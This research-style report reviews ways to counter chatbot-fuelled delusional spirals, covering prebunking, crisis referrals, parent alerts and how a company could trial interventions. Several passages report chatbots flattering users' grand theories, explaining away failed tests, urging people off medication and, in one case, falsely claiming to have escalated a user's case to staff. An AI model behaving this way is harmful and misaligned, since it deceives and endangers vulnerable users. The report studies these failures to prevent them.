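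A fact-check label does supply information, because it shows that someone has investigated the claim and found it false. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments in which 14,133 Americans judged true and false news posts. Some participants saw labels on most of the false posts, and others saw no labels. Labels reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.6%. These are relative reductions, so if people had believed 40% of the false posts without labels, they would have believed about 29% with them.

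Labels also worked on people who distrusted fact-checkers, though less well, reducing belief by 12.9% and willingness to share by 16.7%. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) offers several explanations. People may doubt fact-checkers in general but still accept that a particular headline is false, or the label may prompt them to read the headline more carefully. They may also worry that sharing something publicly marked as false would hurt their reputation, which could explain why sharing fell more than belief.

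*Fact-checking works* (2024), published by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, cites a Meta figure that at least 53% of Europeans who see a fact-check warning before sharing disinformation on Facebook or Instagram decide not to post it. This figure has no comparison group, so some of these people might have changed their minds without the warning.

### Why a delusional spiral is harder to prebunk

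A fact-checker can label a news story because thousands of people see the same story, but nobody has checked a theory that one user developed last night. The theory also changes during the conversation. A user might first say they have noticed a pattern in prime numbers, then that the pattern is new, and a week later that it could break the encryption used by banks. Each claim is only slightly bolder than the one before, and a label on the last claim would come after the user had accepted the earlier ones.

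The user's familiarity with the theory is another obstacle. Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled?* describes a meta-analysis in which having seen a headline before had the strongest effect on whether people believed it. A user in a spiral may have read and written versions of the same claim hundreds of times. Guo and colleagues' briefing helped only with unfamiliar topics, so it may not help with a theory the user already knows well.

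The user also wants the theory to be true. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* lists three reasons people believe false information: they cannot tell it from true information, they accept too much of everything, or they are biased towards their own side. Inoculation addresses people's ability to tell true from false, though critics argue that it mainly changes how much they believe overall. In a spiral, bias may matter most. Being good at reasoning may not help, since the Max Planck Society reports that people who scored higher on analytical thinking were more biased towards news that suited their politics. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may be harder to discount than misinformation because it concerns the user's view of themselves and not the outside world.

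General lessons therefore seem unlikely to have a large effect. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, a meta-analysis covering 27,996 people, found an average effect size of only 0.16. It suggests that the effect could exceed 0.3 if interventions used several recommended methods, such as checking the facts and tailoring the content to the specific belief. A chatbot that argues back can do both. However, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations did not lastingly improve people's ability to tell true claims from false ones, so people might be no better prepared for the next false claim.

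### What a prebunk for chatbot users would have to teach

The warnings that Orchinik and Rand showed people before a political chat are the closest thing to a successful prebunk for chatbot users. They contain only the first half of an inoculation, a notice that the chatbot may be one-sided, and leave out the second half, an example with a refutation.

A full prebunking exercise could show a chatbot praising a harmless theory, such as that people with longer surnames sleep better, and then praising the opposite theory in a new conversation. This would show that the praise depends on what the user says and is not evidence for the theory. Users could also try this with their own theories. But the exercise could backfire with a newer model that agrees less readily. If the chatbot corrected both theories, users might conclude that they could trust its praise even in a conversation lasting weeks.

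The lesson would also need to cover what happens later in a spiral. In the logs of the 19 users, chatbots told people their ideas had grand significance, explained away a failed test and dismissed the doubts of people they knew. A short invented conversation could include all three.

The lesson should also teach users what to do next, because the simulated feeds showed that recognising the pattern is not enough. For example, users could show the claim, without the conversation behind it, to someone who knows the subject. The lesson should also remind them that a chatbot's agreement does not make an idea wrong. Otherwise, they might respond like the Estonian students who rejected more of ChatGPT's correct answers after a lesson on its failings.

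Lessons are hard to time because they work best before the user is attached to a belief, but people forget them within weeks. In the earlier worked example, a user who discounted all 12 of the sycophantic bot's confirmations was 83% confident in the false belief. If she had forgotten the lesson after the sixth confirmation and stopped discounting, she would have reached 96%.

A lesson shown when people open an account would reach them early and wouldn't depend on detecting who is at risk. But most people would probably skip an optional lesson, as new Norwegian casino customers did. A compulsory lesson might also do little to change their behaviour, since one had little effect on those customers' gambling.

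A company could time the lesson better by repeating it as a booster whenever a user asks whether an idea is real, a question Allan Brooks asked many times. Maertens and colleagues note that inoculation can still help people who have already seen the misinformation, though the examples they studied were much less personal than a delusion.

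## Referral to crisis lines, clinicians and trusted people

A referral can protect a user without changing what they believe, as long as it connects them with someone who helps. The chatbot has to show the referral, the user has to click the link or note the number and then make contact, and someone has to answer.

Some users are lost at each stage of a referral, and the losses compound. Suppose 100 users are in danger and a chatbot shows a crisis line to 80 of them. Of those 80, 20 contact the line, counsellors answer 16, and 12 get help. If the other rates stayed the same, showing the line to all 100 would raise the number helped to 15, while persuading half of the original 80 to make contact would raise it to 24.

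### Whether the chatbot offers a referral

Most tests of chatbots cover only the first stage, whether the chatbot gives a referral. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) found that general-purpose chatbots gave a crisis referral in 82.9% of test conversations about suicidal thoughts, and in 96.7% once the user was planning suicide. Companion apps gave one in only 5.4% of the conversations about suicidal thoughts. They still did about 60% as much sympathetic listening as the general-purpose chatbots, so a user could feel heard without learning where to find help.

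Some referrals are also too vague to act on. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), an open-source model nearly always urged users to seek help but did not consistently name a specific service.

Users often turn down the first suggestion to seek outside help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) describes a test in which researchers refuse outside help up to ten times and then change the subject. They record whether the chatbot keeps recommending human help, asks about the user's safety or presents itself as the user's source of support. A chatbot that offers itself as a substitute for human help makes it easier for the user to keep refusing.

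### Whether people follow it

Search engines and social networks have shown helpline banners for years, but few researchers have checked whether people use the helplines. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock noted this gap in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (2019), and Cohen, Dobias and colleagues noted it again in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (2023).

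Jaroszewski and colleagues ran their trial on Koko, an app where users anonymously help one another with stressful situations. Software and, in uncertain cases, human moderators identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a risk of serious, imminent physical harm. All saw a list of crisis services. Koko had randomly assigned about half to also be asked, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?"

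Only 21.8% answered "very likely". The rest saw a menu of common reasons for not using the services. They most often chose "I just want to chat" (53.1%), not wanting the police called (42.5%) and thoughts that felt too intense (30.7%). Tapping a reason brought up a short, sympathetic reply. Users who feared the police, for example, learned that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

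Koko later asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. The typical person replied about 11 hours after seeing the list. Among the 652 who replied, 48.9% of the intervention group said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group. That is a relative increase of 23% (95% interval 3% to 46%), or one extra person using a service for every 11 who received the intervention. If nobody who didn't reply had used a service, the rates would be 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person for every 23. The intervention group includes users who had answered "very likely" and so never saw the menu. Among the users in this group who replied, 69.0% of those who answered "very likely" said they had used a service, compared with 43.3% of those who saw the menu.

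These figures are self-reported, and one of the researchers co-founded Koko. Among users who had told Koko it was wrong to think they were in crisis, 40.7% of those who later replied said they had tried a service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some had been hiding a crisis. Others may have counted opening a link as trying a service.

A Dutch helpline tested a similar approach and recorded clicks. About 3,800 people a month take a self-test for suicidal thoughts on its website. Most have severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% continue to the page about contacting the helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, 2024) reports a trial of 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts who were not already very likely to make contact. One group received a message tailored to their reason for holding back, with quotes from counsellors and someone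 who had sought help, and the other received general advice.

Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who received the tailored message clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who received general advice, so tailoring did not detectably increase click-throughs. It did slightly raise people's stated likelihood of contacting the helpline later, from 2.55 to 2.78 on a five-point scale.

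The two trials' results may be compatible. Both Dutch groups had to say why they might not want to talk to a counsellor, whereas Koko asked only the intervention group about using the services. If the question itself makes people reconsider, the Dutch control group also received the effective part of the intervention. In the Koko trial, neither the type nor the number of reasons people explored predicted whether they used a service, which also suggests that the replies may not have produced the effect. Alternatively, the Dutch message may have encouraged people to make contact later, which an anonymous helpline could not track.

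The final screen may have mattered more than the message. It offered two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", and about a third of people in each group chose the helpline. The usual figure is under 10%, though the comparison is rough because these people had volunteered for a study. Still, a chatbot company could easily test adding a button.

### After the user makes contact

Neither trial measured the last two stages: whether anyone answered and whether the conversation helped. The type of service seems to affect who makes contact. In Koko's intervention group, 18.5% of the people who replied said they had used a crisis text line and 5.2% a suicide hotline. People already typing to a chatbot may also find it easier to message a counsellor than to phone one.

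In a supported handover, the chatbot would open that text conversation, pass on a summary the user had approved and stay until a counsellor replied. This would remove several points at which people give up. No trial appears to have compared such a handover with giving only a telephone number, and no published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a chatbot's referral gets more people to human help.

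Related tools are in development. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (*Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, 2024) adapted the Koko approach for people whose suicidal thoughts researchers were already monitoring. ResourceBot follows fixed rules. A chatbot that writes its own replies could respond to a reason for not seeking help that nobody had anticipated, but it could also agree that the user doesn't need help. Allan, Khazem and colleagues (*Feasibility trial of a single session of crisis response planning*) randomised 51 adolescents to a chat-based crisis plan or one of two other single sessions, but the trial was too small to establish how well such plans work.

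### Why delusions are harder

Someone with suicidal thoughts is usually in distress, even if they refuse help, but someone who believes they have made a historic discovery may feel better than ever and see no reason to seek help.

When Jaroszewski and colleagues asked earlier Koko users why they had ignored the crisis services, one of the most common answers was that they were not in danger and could handle things themselves. The researchers left this reason off the menu in the Koko trial because they could not know whether a particular user was mistaken, and they feared that contradicting people would put them off seeking help. In the Dutch trial, the most common reason was "I don't think that my problems are serious enough", and the tailored messages that addressed it and the other reasons did not increase clicks. These trials are the best evidence on referral, but they offer little guidance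 on how to respond to people who don't think they need help, which is the objection people in a delusional spiral are most likely to raise.

A user can also fit the referral into their belief. If they think a company is hiding a conscious being inside its software, a crisis-line number may look like an attempt to discredit them. The chatbot can also later contradict its own referral. Futurism reports several cases in which ChatGPT encouraged people with a mental illness to stop taking their medication or agreed that professionals had misdiagnosed them.

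Users might be more willing to accept a referral if it addressed a problem they already recognise. Clinicians often start with such a problem when a patient rejects a diagnosis. A user who would never see a doctor about a delusion might see one about having slept only six hours in three days, and the doctor could then notice the delusion. Chatbot companies could test this wording against a standard mental-health referral by comparing how many users complete an appointment.

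### How people reach care for early psychosis

Many countries have specialist services for people in the first years of a psychotic illness. Researchers in these services measure the duration of untreated psychosis, which is the time from the first clear symptoms to treatment. This is often months, and people who wait longer tend to do worse. Part of the link may be that slowly developing illnesses are harder to notice and to treat.

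Relatives often notice the change first and make the first call. Other people reach care through a family doctor, an emergency department or the police. In Norway, the TIPS project combined public information campaigns with teams that anyone, including relatives and teachers, could contact directly. People in the areas it covered started treatment sooner than people in comparison areas. The campaigns taught the people around a patient what to look for, so the approach did not depend on the patient recognising the illness.

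The chatbot cases follow the same pattern. In Shah and Morrin's report, the manic man's partner and a friend took him to hospital, and the parents of the 13-year-old girl found her messages. A referral shown only to the user may therefore miss the person most likely to act on it.

That person may be using a chatbot too. In the Koko trial, 264 of the 1,580 users said they had been posting about someone else, and nearly half of those who later replied had tried a crisis service. A chatbot could similarly help someone who writes that their brother has stopped sleeping and thinks his phone is choosing him for a mission, by explaining which signs are urgent, how to talk to him without arguing about the belief and how to reach a local early-psychosis team.

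Family is not always a safe or available route. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis often did so after a conflict with someone in their support network. They chose a chatbot mainly because it was easy to access and because they feared being judged or burdening another person. The study proposes using chatbots to help people prepare to contact someone. For a user in a delusional spiral, that could be a friend the user does not suspect of being part of the plot.

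### Alerts to trusted contacts and parents

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature can bring in another person even if the user does not reach out during the crisis. A spokesperson reported "good adoption" to NPR (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026) but gave no numbers. The feature did not work in voice conversations. OpenAI said that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to users who are typing about suicidal thoughts, but setting it up and waiting for the contact to accept may take too long by then.

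In focus groups held by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts said they wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, warned that people who see themselves as a burden may not agree to name anyone.

OpenAI also lets users change their mind and remove their contact at any time, but someone who becomes suspicious of their family could remove the person best placed to help. The company acknowledges that an alert may not reflect exactly what the user is going through, and it has not published how often its reviewers send a mistaken alert or miss a real crisis.

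Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive alerts without the teenager naming them as a contact. According to The Decoder, the system can also alert emergency services if necessary. In July 2026, OpenAI extended the alerts to cases where it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, according to an update in *Memperkenalkan pengawasan orang tua*, the Indonesian version of its parental-controls announcement. The listed triggers do not include delusions.

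The most detailed outside test comes from Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Testers posed as teenagers and sent messages about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and other conditions.

| Accounts linked to a parent | Length of testing | Messages that warranted a crisis referral | Alerts to the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new accounts | 5 to 60 minutes each | Explicit disclosures on every account | None |
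| One account, before the August 2026 launch of ChatGPT for Teens | Several weeks | 541 of 990 | Two, arriving three hours and three days after the first crisis disclosure |
| Another account, after the launch | Several weeks | 251 of 450 | Two, both within an hour |

ChatGPT's own replies were also unreliable. After the launch, they omitted more than one in four of the crisis referrals that child psychiatrists had judged necessary.

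Common Sense Media concluded that ChatGPT's parent alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings. OpenAI told the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Only some of the new accounts had been linked for less time than that, so the delay cannot explain every missing alert.

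Subscription tier could also explain the difference, as well as history, because the new accounts were free and those that produced alerts were paid. One alert can cover a whole conversation, so two alerts for 251 messages do not mean a detection rate below 1%. The tests do show that a teenager can write explicitly about suicide for up to an hour without a parent being told. Neither of the later alerts included the time of the conversation, which made it harder for a parent to judge how urgently to act.

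### Bringing a trained person into the chat

Moore and colleagues propose that crisis responders review conversations flagged by software and step in directly. The user would not have to open a link, make a call or explain everything again. The responder could also see what the chatbot had been telling the user, which a crisis-line counsellor normally cannot see.

Services that counsel people entirely by text already exist. *Suicidal Ideation Among Children and Young Adults* describes krisenchat, a free German service that young people can contact at any hour through WhatsApp or SMS. Its volunteer counsellors have a professional background in health or social work. If someone is acutely suicidal, the counsellors consult an on-call team that includes doctors and psychotherapists. Young people choose to contact krisenchat, but a responder who joined a chatbot conversation would often be uninvited.

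Some users would welcome a human responder joining the conversation. Allan Brooks wanted a person at OpenAI to look at his case, and ChatGPT falsely told him that it had arranged this. But a user with paranoid beliefs might think the responder was part of the plot against them, or refuse to believe that the responder was human.

Staffing would also limit the idea. NPR estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. Spending half an hour with each would take 500,000 hours, the full-time work of about 12,500 responders. A company would have to select the most urgent cases, and software makes mistakes when it does this. Moore and colleagues found that 12 of the 81 messages their software flagged as suicidal, and 51 of the 133 it flagged as violent, were false alarms. The messages all came from people who had been through delusional spirals, so a larger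 share of flags would probably be wrong in ordinary conversations. The researchers recommend using their tool as a filter before human review.

### Privacy and the cost of wrong alerts

Human review means strangers read conversations users may have thought were private. Trusted Contact limits the intrusion by requiring consent in advance and not showing the contact the chat. Extending it to delusions would be harder to justify, because reviewers would have to judge whether a belief was delusional, religious, fictional or just unusual. A mistaken message to a relative about someone's sanity could damage the relationship, and a later correction might not repair it.

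An accurate alert can also do harm. One of the fictional teenagers in Common Sense Media's tests had an abusive father, and one test message warned that the father would kill the teenager if ChatGPT contacted him. The testers treated the missing alerts as failures, but an alert could have endangered a real child in that situation. Someone who believes that others are watching them would have real evidence for that belief if they learned that software had scanned their messages and contacted their family.

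Alerts could also discourage people from being honest. Fear of the police was already one of the most common reasons Koko's users gave for avoiding crisis services. If users expect a chatbot to report them, some will hide their most dangerous thoughts or move to a companion app that rarely refers anyone to help.

People who have already had a psychotic episode could reduce some of these risks by choosing the contact and the warning signs while they are well. They might agree, for example, that ChatGPT should message a sister if they chat through two nights in a row. Reviewers would then not have to judge the belief. Such a plan would not help people in a first episode, who made up 17 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis at Vanderbilt. A chatbot could instead ask them who would want to know how they are doing and offer to help write a message to that person, leaving the user to decide whether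 to send it.

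## How an AI company could test an intervention

Companies already run randomised trials of sales chatbots on live users. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned visitors on 100 shopping sites to one of two such chatbots or to none, with human staff as a further option on some sites. The trial also included an A/A test, which treats two groups identically to check that the system itself does not create differences between them. The test passed on 98 of the 100 sites.

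A company could use the same methods to test whether a reality check or a break interrupts a delusional spiral. But spirals are rare, the people in them may be ill, and a well-meant message could make them worse. The company should therefore begin with tests that cannot hurt anyone and, before each stage starts, publish the conditions for moving to the next.

| Stage | Who takes part | What the company must show before going further |
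|---|---|---|
| Screening | Simulated users and replayed conversations | The intervention appears when it should, rarely appears in harmless conversations, and the chatbot does not undermine it afterwards |
| Volunteer trials | Consenting adults with ordinary false beliefs | Confidence in the false belief is lower a month later than after a neutral interruption, without more distress or more doubt about true beliefs |
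| Live trial | Users who agreed in advance and whose conversations reviewers have confirmed as spirals | Confidence is lower at one month, and no sign of serious harm has emerged |
| Clinical follow-up | Trial participants who agree to see a clinician | Clinicians who do not know what each person received also find an improvement |

### Screening on simulated users

Simulated users have no beliefs to change, so testing with them can only rule out bad interventions. The company should test the consumer product, not just the API, and continue each conversation for at least 20 turns after the intervention. The simulated user should dispute the message, ask the chatbot what it meant and later bring the belief up again.

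Judges should score the parts of a reply separately, because a single pass or fail would not show that a reply both validated and challenged a false claim. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a grader noticed that GPT-5, tested through the API, consistently challenged a user's false claims but often began with a short statement that seemed to validate them.

The company also needs long, harmless conversations, such as novel-writing, religious discussion and amateur physics, to check whether its detector goes off too often. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension in which a second language model checked replies from ChatGPT and Claude for 14 kinds of problem, including flattery and invented facts. The extension flagged about 43% of replies, and a warning that common cannot identify the few users who are in danger.

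### Trials with volunteers

The volunteers would be adults who are at least 50% confident of something false, such as a medical myth or a theory of their own that an expert can refute. Researchers would exclude people with a history of psychosis or mania and would not plant any new beliefs. After the intervention, participants would resume normal use of the chatbot for a month. They would also rate their confidence in some true beliefs, so that an intervention that made them doubt everything would fail the test.

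OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab have already run a trial of similar length on emotional use of ChatGPT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes it alongside an analysis of the live service, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results. Participants received specially configured ChatGPT accounts and agreed to use them for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

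An ethics board approved the trial, the researchers registered their questions in advance, and participants gave informed consent. The trial is good evidence that a company can change its chatbot for consenting users and spend a month tracking how their lives are going as well as how they use it.

A test of interventions would also need to overcome the trial's limits. Of 2,539 people recruited, only 981 (39%) completed it, even though completion paid $100. They used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, whereas Allan Brooks averaged more than ten hours. Loneliness fell slightly over the month, but every group used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out causes such as holidays or the season. People who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how long to chat, so heavy use may have been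 a symptom rather than a cause.

Phang and colleagues regret having no group without a chatbot and urge researchers to study unusually heavy users. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, did include a group without a chatbot. They assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and checked four weeks later whether they were still doing so.

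Elangovan and colleagues' field study shows why a company should measure people's behavior as well as ask them whether an intervention helped. For one week, the study's extension recorded problems without showing them to the 45 participants, and for the next week it displayed warnings. Afterwards, 44 participants said the tool had made them more aware of potential harms. But participants challenged the chatbot, checked a claim or asked for a source after 10.8% of the visible warnings and 8.7% of the hidden ones, which was not a significant difference. Some also felt more comfortable trusting replies that had no warning, so a volunteer trial should check whether people become more likely to believe false statements that the system misses.

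### A live trial with five arms

For the live trial, the company would invite a random sample of adult users to join a research panel. When software flagged a panel member's conversation, a trained reviewer would read the messages up to that point and confirm that the user's confidence in a false belief had been rising for several days. The system would then randomly assign the user to one of five arms, starting with their next message:

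- **No interruption.** The chatbot replies as it normally would.
- **Neutral interruption.** A card about an unrelated setting appears, and the user has to close it.
- **Break.** A card pauses the account until the next morning, with crisis contacts still available.
- **Reality-check prompt.** The chatbot gives evidence against the particular belief, corrects its own earlier endorsements and suggests a safe test that the user can carry out.
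- **Referral.** The chatbot offers to help the user contact a friend, a clinician or a text line, with a button that opens the message.

Anyone who mentioned suicide, self-harm or violence would immediately get the company's full crisis response, whichever arm they were in.

The company should randomise users rather than conversations, because memory carries over between conversations. If someone got a reality check on Monday and no interruption on Tuesday, they would still remember the correction on Tuesday, and the chatbot might still draw on it. In the reality-check arm, the correction should stay in the chatbot's memory, because there is little point in testing a correction if the chatbot goes back to endorsing the belief the next day. The trial could not then separate the effect of the message from the effect of the memory.

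The system should also balance the arms by type of belief, because a message that helps someone with a grand theory could frighten someone who thinks they are being watched. Of the 102 accounts in which Morrin and colleagues found delusions, 57% involved grandiose beliefs and 34% persecutory ones.

### Compared with what?

The psychologist Ben Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (Tappin, 2026) that a chatbot's effect depends on the alternative it is compared with. One of his examples is a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for mental health treatment, in which users improved more than people on a waiting list. But knowing that you are waiting for treatment can itself make you feel worse, so Therabot might have shown a smaller benefit if compared with another treatment.

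In the live trial, comparing the reality check with no interruption shows whether adding it to the product would help. Comparing it with the neutral card shows whether its content matters or whether any interruption would have the same effect. The no-interruption arm should use the company's current model, because almost any intervention would seem effective compared with an older, more sycophantic model.

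Neither comparison shows whether users would be better off without the chatbot. To judge that, Tappin would want to know what they would do instead, which might be talking to a friend, searching the web or brooding alone. The same problem can arise within the trial if many users in the break arm turn to a rival chatbot, because the trial is then partly comparing one chatbot with another.

### What to measure

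Researchers would collect six outcomes, one day and one month after the interruption.

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the belief | A rating from 0 to 100 of a statement in the user's own words |
| Intended action | What the user plans to do about the belief in the next week, rated for danger by people who do not know the user's arm |
| Contact with other people | Time spent with others, and whether the user has discussed the belief with anyone |
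| Distress | A short standard questionnaire |
| Return to the topic | The company's logs |
| Moves to another chatbot | The user's own report, plus a browser extension for those who agree to install it |

A university should send the questions by email, because users might answer differently if the chatbot asked. Asking about the belief alongside other claims the user has discussed, some of them true, would avoid singling it out and would show whether the user had become better or worse at telling true claims from false ones.

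The main outcome should be confidence at one month, because an interruption that wears off by then has not ended the spiral. The company has to commit to this before the test starts, because measuring six outcomes at two times gives it 12 results to choose from. If those results were independent and the intervention did nothing, there would be a 46% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level.

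People who are certain of their belief, or angry about being challenged, may ignore the survey. The logs cover everyone, so researchers could check whether non-respondents in one arm returned to the topic more often than non-respondents in another.

### How many people the trial needs

Trials usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a chosen size if it exists, with a 5% risk of a false positive if there is no effect. The corresponding values from the bell curve are 0.84 and 1.96, and the square of their sum is 7.84. For a difference in averages, the number of people needed in each arm is

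2 × 7.84 ÷ d²

For a fall in the share of people with some outcome from p₁ to p₂, it is

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

| Effect to detect | People per arm |
|---|---|
| A difference in confidence of d = 0.15 | About 700 |
| A fall from 0.1% to 0.08% among all users | About 352,000 |
| A fall from 20% to 16% among flagged users | About 1,440 |

If confidence ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a d of 0.15 is a difference of just under 4 points. In the last two rows, the outcome might be acting on the belief, such as confronting a supposed persecutor. Both rows describe a cut of one fifth, but a trial of all users needs about 240 times as many people as a trial of those already at risk, because hardly any users would act on such a belief even without the intervention.

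The five-arm trial needs more than 700 people per arm because it makes three main comparisons: the break, the reality check and the referral, each against the neutral card. Dividing the 5% risk of a false positive among these comparisons raises the requirement to about 930 per arm. Many people will also fail to answer the final survey. In the Koko trial, Jaroszewski and colleagues got follow-up answers from 41% of participants, even though they asked within hours. At a 40% response rate, each arm would need to start with about 2,300 people, or 11,600 in total.

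### What false flags do to the trial and to users

Because spirals are rare, most of the users a detector flags will not be in one. Suppose that 0.1% of users are in a spiral, and that the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 who are in a spiral and 9,990 who are not, so only about 8% of the flagged users would be in a spiral.

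If the company enrolled everyone the detector flagged, an intervention with a d of 0.15 in true cases and no effect on anyone else would have an average d of about 0.012. Detecting that would take roughly 102,000 people per arm instead of 700.

An intervention could also harm the people it interrupts by mistake. If a reality check helped one in five true cases and upset one in 20 of the others, then of every 1,000 flagged users, it would help about 17 and upset about 46. Some mistakes would be trivial, such as telling a novelist that her fictional aliens are not real, but others could be dangerous, such as telling a woman with a real stalker that nobody is following her.

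Requiring two independent signals reduces false flags. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes an experiment that invited Reddit users to talk with a chatbot about their behaviour only if moderators had removed one of their comments and a classifier had also rated that comment toxic. Suppose a second check on spirals confirmed 80% of the true cases and 5% of the false ones. Among the million users, 720 true cases and about 500 false ones would remain flagged, so 59% of the remaining flags would be correct. However, the second check would miss another 180 people who are in a spiral. It would also help less if both checks tended to make the same mistakes, as two language models might.

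A detector's success rate in testing may not carry over to the live product. In testing, about 90% of the flags from Koko's classifier were correct. Roughly one in five of the test posts described a real crisis, judging by the classifier's other accuracy figures. Crises were probably much rarer in the live app, where the classifier flagged only 5.4% of the users who posted, so a larger share of its flags there may have been wrong.

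Human reviewers would remove most of the remaining errors before anyone was interrupted. If the reviewers made no mistakes, finding 11,600 true cases would require a panel of about 16 million people and reviewing nearly 20,000 conversations. Sixteen million is 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users in October 2025, so only the largest companies could run this trial. A smaller company could aim to detect a larger effect (d = 0.3), which would require a quarter as many people.

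### Consent

Phang and colleagues write that users should be informed about any experiment on emotional wellbeing and opt in to it. Koko assigned all 39,450 new users to a group at sign-up without asking for separate consent, relying on terms and conditions that allowed it to share their posts for research. Users can lose trust in a company that runs experiments this way. Motherboard reported that Koko later tried using AI to help users write to one another, but this proved highly controversial and Koko eventually abandoned the idea.

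There is a serious argument for randomising people without asking them first. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016) describes the plan for a trial in patients who had reported frequent thoughts of death or self-harm on a routine questionnaire. The researchers randomly assigned every eligible patient to usual care or an offer of one of two programmes, and asked only those offered a programme whether they wanted it. They argued that a trial limited to volunteers would not show what happens when a health system offers outreach to everyone. They also argued that the study added little risk, because patients in usual care received the same care they would have had without it. Ethics boards at all three health systems approved the plan.

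The second argument is weaker for a chatbot company. The health systems had not caused their patients' suicidal thoughts, whereas the chatbot may be strengthening the user's belief. The company also decides what its usual treatment is. The trial described here therefore uses a panel of people who have opted in. People who distrust the company are unlikely to join, so the results may not apply to them.

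Asking for consent in advance is better than asking when the software flags someone. A frightened user invited at that point would learn that the company had been monitoring their messages, and a person in a psychotic episode may be unable to weigh the risks. The consent form should state that staff may read flagged conversations and that the system may pause the account. Users should be able to leave the panel at any time without losing access to the chatbot.

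### Withholding a safeguard

Users in the no-interruption and neutral arms would get no new help with a belief that the company knows may be dangerous. This would be hard to defend if anyone knew that the other arms worked. But a sympathetic intervention can do harm. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022), a trial by Simon and colleagues, tested two programmes. In one, care managers checked on patients and helped them get treatment. The other taught patients skills online for coping with painful emotions. According to a summary in Physician's Weekly, care management made no significant difference, while patients offered the skills training had a 29% higher risk of self-harm over 18 months than patients in usual care (97.5% interval 2% to 64%). Without the comparison group, the health systems might have kept offering the skills training.

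The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof leaves people exposed to harm. A company could partly avoid this dilemma by choosing at random which users get a new safeguard first. Companies often release features to some users before others, so this would produce evidence without delaying the release.

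The company can also limit how much help it withholds. It should keep the existing crisis referrals and any legally required notices in every arm, and after a month it should offer everyone whatever has worked best so far. Another option is to give every arm some form of help. *Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth With Suicidal Ideation*, a trial protocol, compares contact with a professional to a set of resources. Such a trial shows which kind of help is better, but not whether either is better than nothing.

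### When to stop

Simon and colleagues planned to check for harm three times a year. Only the statistician and an independent monitoring board would see the results, and the board could suspend a programme that was increasing suicide attempts. A chatbot trial needs a similar board and more frequent checks, because its results would arrive within weeks. The board should pause an arm on weaker evidence of harm than the company would need to claim a benefit. This would sometimes stop a harmless intervention, but continuing a harmful one would be worse.

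The trial would be too small to detect an increase in the worst outcomes. If 1% of participants had a serious crisis within a month, detecting a 29% rise would take about 21,000 people per arm. The board should therefore also watch for more common warning signs, such as planning to confront someone, losing sleep or stopping medication. It could read the conversation that preceded each serious event to see whether the user had mentioned the intervention. Simon and colleagues had no such record, and could not have established the cause of each of the several hundred suicide attempts they expected.

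They planned no early check for benefits because most results would arrive after enrolment had ended. In a chatbot trial, one-month results would come in while people were still joining. If one arm were clearly doing better, the board could end the trial and give that intervention to everyone.

### Who sees the data

A company may be reluctant to keep an intervention that reduces use of its product, as TikTok's reported plans for its time-limit prompt illustrate. The company should publish how usage changes, but should not consider usage when judging whether the intervention has succeeded.

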